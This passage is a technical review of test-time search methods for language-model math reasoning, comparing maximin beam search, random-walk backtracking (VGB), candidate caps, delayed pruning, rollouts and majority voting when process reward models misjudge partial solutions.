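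To set λ, a developer would ideally measure the scorer's errors, ν, on prefixes of known value and use

$$\lambda=\sqrt{\nu^{\top}K^{+}\nu},$$

where K⁺ is the inverse of K, or its nearest equivalent if K has none. This is the smallest λ that allows the observed errors. Take two prefixes with a similarity of 0.95. If the scorer overrates both by 0.2, λ is about 0.20. If it overrates one and underrates the other by 0.2, λ is 1.26, because errors that change so sharply between near-copies need a much looser limit.

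True values are rarely available, so Joo and Klabjan replace each error with the largest variation in step scores within that partial solution. This is a crude substitute. If a PRM gives 0.95 to every step of several wrong solutions, the scores don't vary, so λ would be zero and the search would become ordinary beam search. Correctly giving one bad step a low score, however, creates a lot of variation and raises the penalty.

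In a test on the same 100 problems, fixed λ values of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 gave accuracies of 71%, 78%, 77% and 74%, and the adaptive rule gave 79%. The adaptive rule solved one more problem than the best fixed value, which doesn't establish Joo and Klabjan's claim that the adaptive λ is essential. Their better argument is that the estimated λ varied widely between problems, so a value tuned on one set might not suit another.

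### What maximin search gained

Joo and Klabjan tested two small policies, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with Skywork-1.5B as the PRM. The search ran up to 16 or 64 parallel solutions and kept a quarter of them after each step. Each table entry gives accuracy with ordinary beam search and then with maximin search. The last column averages the four relative gains in its row.

| Policy and budget | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average relative gain |
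|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 16 | 87.4 → 88.9 | 72.4 → 76.8 | 8.9 → 16.7 | 13.3 → 15.6 | 28% |
| Qwen, 64 | 87.5 → 89.3 | 76.6 → 78.8 | 15.6 → 16.7 | 17.8 → 17.8 | 3% |
| Phi, 16 | 88.9 → 89.8 | 63.2 → 63.8 | 4.4 → 8.9 | 2.2 → 2.2 | 26% |
| Phi, 64 | 91.4 → 91.2 | 66.4 → 70.2 | 7.8 → 8.9 | 6.7 → 7.8 | 9% |

Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17 to 35%, but the row averages in their table run from 3 to 28%. The large averages come from the AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. Phi's score on AIME 2024 doubled with a budget of 16, but that amounts to four more correct answers in 90 attempts over three runs. On GSM8K and MATH-500 alone, the average relative gain is 2.5%, or 1.9 percentage points.

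In the paper's text, Phi improves from 6.7% to 13.3% on AIME 2024 with a budget of 64, but the table lists 7.8% and 8.9%. Maximin search was "best or tied-best" in 14 of 16 settings, but four of those 14 were ties on the AIME sets.

The results on the larger sets, GSM8K and MATH-500, are still encouraging. Maximin search beat ordinary beam search in seven of eight comparisons, and it beat best-of-N in all eight, by 1.6 points on average. Phi's rise from 66.4% to 70.2% on MATH-500 is 19 more problems out of 500, which could be chance on its own. With a budget of 16, maximin search added only 0.27% to the running time.

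The gains also depended on how varied the candidates were. Maximin search beat a beam search guided by the policy's own probabilities by 8.0 points at a sampling temperature of 0.3, which makes the policy's outputs more alike, and by 4.0 points at 1.0. This fits the idea that the penalty helps most when near-copies would otherwise fill the beam.

Maximin search also lost much less accuracy than ordinary beam search in Joo and Klabjan's test with random noise. They give the starting accuracies on their 100 problems as 79% for maximin search and 76% for ordinary search, but the declines they report match starting points of 74% and 71%. If those lower figures are right, noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 reduced maximin search from 74% to 73% and ordinary search from 71% to 62%. At a standard deviation of 3.0, accuracy was 70% for maximin search and 59% for ordinary search.

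This noise was independent for each score, whereas the penalty's derivation assumes that similar prefixes share errors. The good result may arise because noise makes step scores vary more within each solution, which raises λ and makes the search rely more on variety. The test therefore shows resistance to random errors, but not what happens when a PRM confidently overrates a whole class of mistakes.

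Ordinary beam search kept improving as the budget rose, so the experiments could not show whether maximin search prevents a collapse. The collapse in Zhou and colleagues' beam searches occurred with a different PRM, a larger budget and the minimum step score.

### Why exact scores don't always save a beam search

Beam search can fail even without scoring errors. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove this with a policy that writes binary digits at random. In a version with 20 digits, a sequence that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise. A sequence that starts with 1 always earns about 0.002.

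The exact expected reward is therefore about 0.001 after an opening 0 and 0.002 after an opening 1, and neither changes before the eleventh digit. By then, a beam of up to 512 prefixes has discarded every sequence that starts with 0, so it returns a sequence with a reward of 0.002. A method that samples sequences in proportion to the policy's probability times the reward would get a reward of 1 about a third of the time.

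The score correctly gives the expected reward if the policy writes the remaining digits without search, but it is a poor guide to what a search could achieve. The search would also choose among those later digits, and after an opening 0 it could easily pick the zeros it needs.

The danger is smaller for mathematics problems, because an answer is either right or wrong. If the search could examine every possible next step, it would always find one with a continuation value at least as high as the current prefix's, so following exact values would lead to a correct answer. Real searches sample only a few steps, so even an exact scorer can rank the wrong opening higher. Suppose one opening leaves a single hard step that the policy gets right half the time, and another leaves four easier steps that it gets right 80% of the time each. Their continuation values are 0.50 and 0.41, so the scorer ranks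 the first opening higher. But with four attempts at every step and an exact scorer, the search would finish the first opening correctly 94% of the time and the second 99%.

### Sampling with random backtracking

Rohatgi and colleagues replace the beam with VGB, a random walk through the tree of prefixes. From the current prefix, the walk can add a step or delete the latest one, and it chooses each move with probability proportional to its weight. The weight of adding a particular step is the policy's probability of that step times the score of the longer prefix. The weight of deleting the latest step is the current prefix's score.

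Suppose the policy has written x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, with a score of 0.65, and these are the only ways to go on:

| Move | Policy's probability | Score | Weight | Chance of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add A | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.400 | 28% |
| Add B | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.255 | 18% |
| Add C | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.120 | 8% |
| Go back | – | 0.65 | 0.650 | 46% |

The walk may still go to B, the faulty line. But if the lines after B score 0.15 on average, the chance of going back from B is 0.85/(0.85 + 0.15), or 85%. B's high score makes the walk more likely to enter the branch, but also more likely to leave it once the later lines score badly.

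More generally, these two effects cancel over a long walk. The walk crosses the link between a prefix and its extension equally often in both directions, so an inflated score adds visits without causing net movement either way. A finished solution has only one link, whose weight is the policy's probability of writing the solution times its final score. If an answer checker supplies that final score, the walk eventually returns correct solutions in the same proportions as the policy writes them, however inaccurate the earlier scores are.

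The earlier scores still affect how long this takes. The main theorem assumes that the final score is exact and that every prefix's score is within a factor F of its true value. The upper limit on the number of moves needed then grows with the square of the solution's length and with F⁴. Branch B's score of 0.85 is 17 times its continuation value of 0.05, and 17⁴ is about 84,000. The search may need far fewer moves than the limit, but the guarantee is weak when the scorer is badly wrong. The theorem gives no guarantee if the scorer gives a viable prefix a score of zero.

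Another theorem requires only that the errors be moderate on average over good solutions, and it needs no answer checker. Its guarantee is weaker, which is that typical good solutions don't become too rare in the output. To get one good answer, a developer would still need to draw several solutions and choose reliably among them.

The walk is slow even when the scores are exact. A prefix's continuation value is the average of its extensions' values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so the weight for going back equals the total weight for going forward. Each move therefore has a 50% chance of going back, except at the start. On average, the walk takes 100 moves to reach the end of a ten-step solution and 900 to reach the end of a thirty-step solution.

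If an answer checker is available, sampling solutions until one passes may take less compute than backtracking. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average. Backtracking becomes worthwhile when unguided success is so rare that repeated sampling would take far longer.

Rohatgi and colleagues tested a practical version that stops at the first finished sequence. They usually compared it with a sampler that used the same weights but could not backtrack. In one artificial task, the scorer tended to recognise a mistake only one position after it occurred. Backtracking found valid sequences faster than the other sampler for most of the scorer's training, and its advantage grew with sequence length.

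They also trained a small language model on strings of matching brackets and had it complete unusual ones. Backtracking gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than methods that choose blocks of text by score, even when those methods could make slightly more calls to the model. For Python test cases written by a 0.5-billion-parameter model, the error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 with backtracking and 92.2 without it. The methods performed about equally well on two other measures, the kinds of object in the tests and the share of distinct tests.

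In the last task, a sentence could not contain the letter "e", and the only scorer was a rule that checked for the letter. GPT-4o-mini generally rated the sentences produced with backtracking as more coherent. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their gains require extra computation. None of these tasks involves solving mathematics problems, and several measure how faithfully a method samples, which matters less to someone who wants one correct answer.

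### Fewer candidates and later pruning

The simplest defence is to cap the number of candidates. This reduces computation, but developers need problems with known answers to find a good cap, which depends on the scorer. In Zhou and colleagues' tests with Llama on MATH-500, cutting the number of candidates from 100 to 8 raised accuracy by 21 points with the PRM but lowered it by 13.6 points with PUM. A cap also leaves the scorer's ranking unchanged, so an overrated mistake is still selected whenever it appears in the smaller pool.

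Developers can also split a fixed budget differently. A budget of sixteen parallel solutions can be split into four kept prefixes with four continuations each, or eight with two each. With sixteen prefixes and one continuation each, the search prunes nothing and becomes best-of-16.

Another option is to let every candidate run for several steps before pruning. This leaves fewer chances to discard the last viable prefix and gives the scorer more evidence each time. Rohatgi and colleagues cite the common observation that a complete segment of text is easier to score than an incomplete one, which suggests pruning after a calculation is finished rather than partway through.

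The table shows the trade-off for a 12-step solution. The search keeps one prefix and samples four continuations of it. The example uses two invented rates. The policy keeps each step viable 80% of the time, and each selection has a 5% chance of losing a viable prefix when there is one.

| Steps between selections | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions still viable at the end | 53% | 66% | 64% | 58% | 45% | 24% |

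Waiting two or three steps helps, but waiting longer hurts because the policy's mistakes accumulate before the search can remove them. All six versions generate the same amount of text. The calculation leaves out any improvement in later scores, which would favour waiting. But if the scorer consistently overrates the same mistake even after several more steps, waiting only postpones the bad choice.

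### Fresh rollouts and voting

A search can test the prefixes it has kept by having the policy finish each one several times, using new completions (rollouts) rather than the ones that were used to choose the prefixes. Suppose four prefixes all have a continuation value of 0.5, and the search picks the one that did best in eight rollouts. Its success rate in those rollouts will average about 0.68 through luck alone, while new rollouts would average 0.5.

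Rollouts take a lot of compute. A ten-step search that keeps four prefixes and samples four continuations of each generates 160 steps. Running eight rollouts from each of the four survivors after step 3 would add 224 steps. Repeating the test after every step would add 1,440, nine times as many as the search generates. One or two checks, at steps that determine the solution's approach, are more realistic.

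A checker for programs or formal proofs can grade the rollouts, which gives a direct estimate of continuation value. On an ordinary mathematics problem the answer is unknown, so rollouts show only which answers a prefix tends to produce. If most rollouts from branch A end in 14 and most from branch B end in 7, they show that the branches disagree but not which is right. The search could score the finished solutions, which are often easier to judge than prefixes, but it would then rely on a learned scorer again.

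Voting selects an answer without using the scorer. The search usually samples complete solutions and returns the most common answer. Hariri and colleagues note that voting also needs a rule for ties and a fallback if no solution contains a readable answer. The drawback is that the policy must write every solution to the end.

Voting works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose the right answer is 14, and the policy gives it in 40% of its solutions, gives 7 in 35%, and scatters the rest among other answers. With 64 solutions, 14 gets more votes than 7 about two times in three, and with 1,000 about 97% of the time. If the two percentages were reversed, more samples would make voting less accurate too, but because of the policy's errors and not the scorer's.

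The solutions also need to be independent. Those that survive a beam search often share their early steps, so sixteen votes for the answer 7 may all come from one faulty step. Joo and Klabjan warn that even separately sampled solutions can share a plausible misconception while the right approach is rare. Their search therefore penalises similarity, unlike voting, which favours agreement.

Essays and research plans have no short answers to count, but a program can compare whole texts and choose the one most like the others. Hariri and colleagues note that the number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of samples, so 64 texts have 2,016 pairs. Joo and Klabjan combined this idea with best-of-N by adding a small bonus for similarity to the other solutions. The bonus changed accuracy on MATH-500 by between −1.2 and +0.6 points, which is no clear benefit.

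### When the scorer is wrong about every candidate

If a scorer overrates every candidate prefix by the same amount, the ranking stays correct and beam search is unaffected. The danger is a scorer that ranks every bad candidate above the viable ones. Suppose 4 of 16 candidates are viable and score 0.60, while the other 12 are wrong and score 0.90. Ordinary beam search with a beam width of four keeps no viable candidate, while choosing four at random would keep at least one 73% of the time.

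Maximin search would need a λ of at least 0.36 to admit a viable prefix, even if the wrong prefixes all contained the same mistake and the viable one was completely unlike them. If the wrong prefixes contained twelve different mistakes and were no more similar to each other than to the viable prefixes, no value of λ would help. A cap is no better, because with only two candidates the search keeps a viable one only if both are viable. Later pruning helps only if the scores become more accurate as the solution continues.

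Sampling candidates in proportion to their scores does less damage than always choosing the highest-scoring one. If the policy is equally likely to write each of the 16 candidates, a forward move goes to a viable one 18% of the time, compared with 25% if the walk ignored the scores. Backtracking can eventually correct this bias if an answer checker judges the finished solutions, but not if the same scorer judges them.

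Rollouts graded by a checker would show that all four surviving prefixes were bad, but the search would already have discarded the viable ones. To recover them, it would have to store discarded prefixes and test some of those too. Independent sampling with a vote does not use the scorer, but the vote favours the right answer only if the policy reaches it more often than any one wrong answer.
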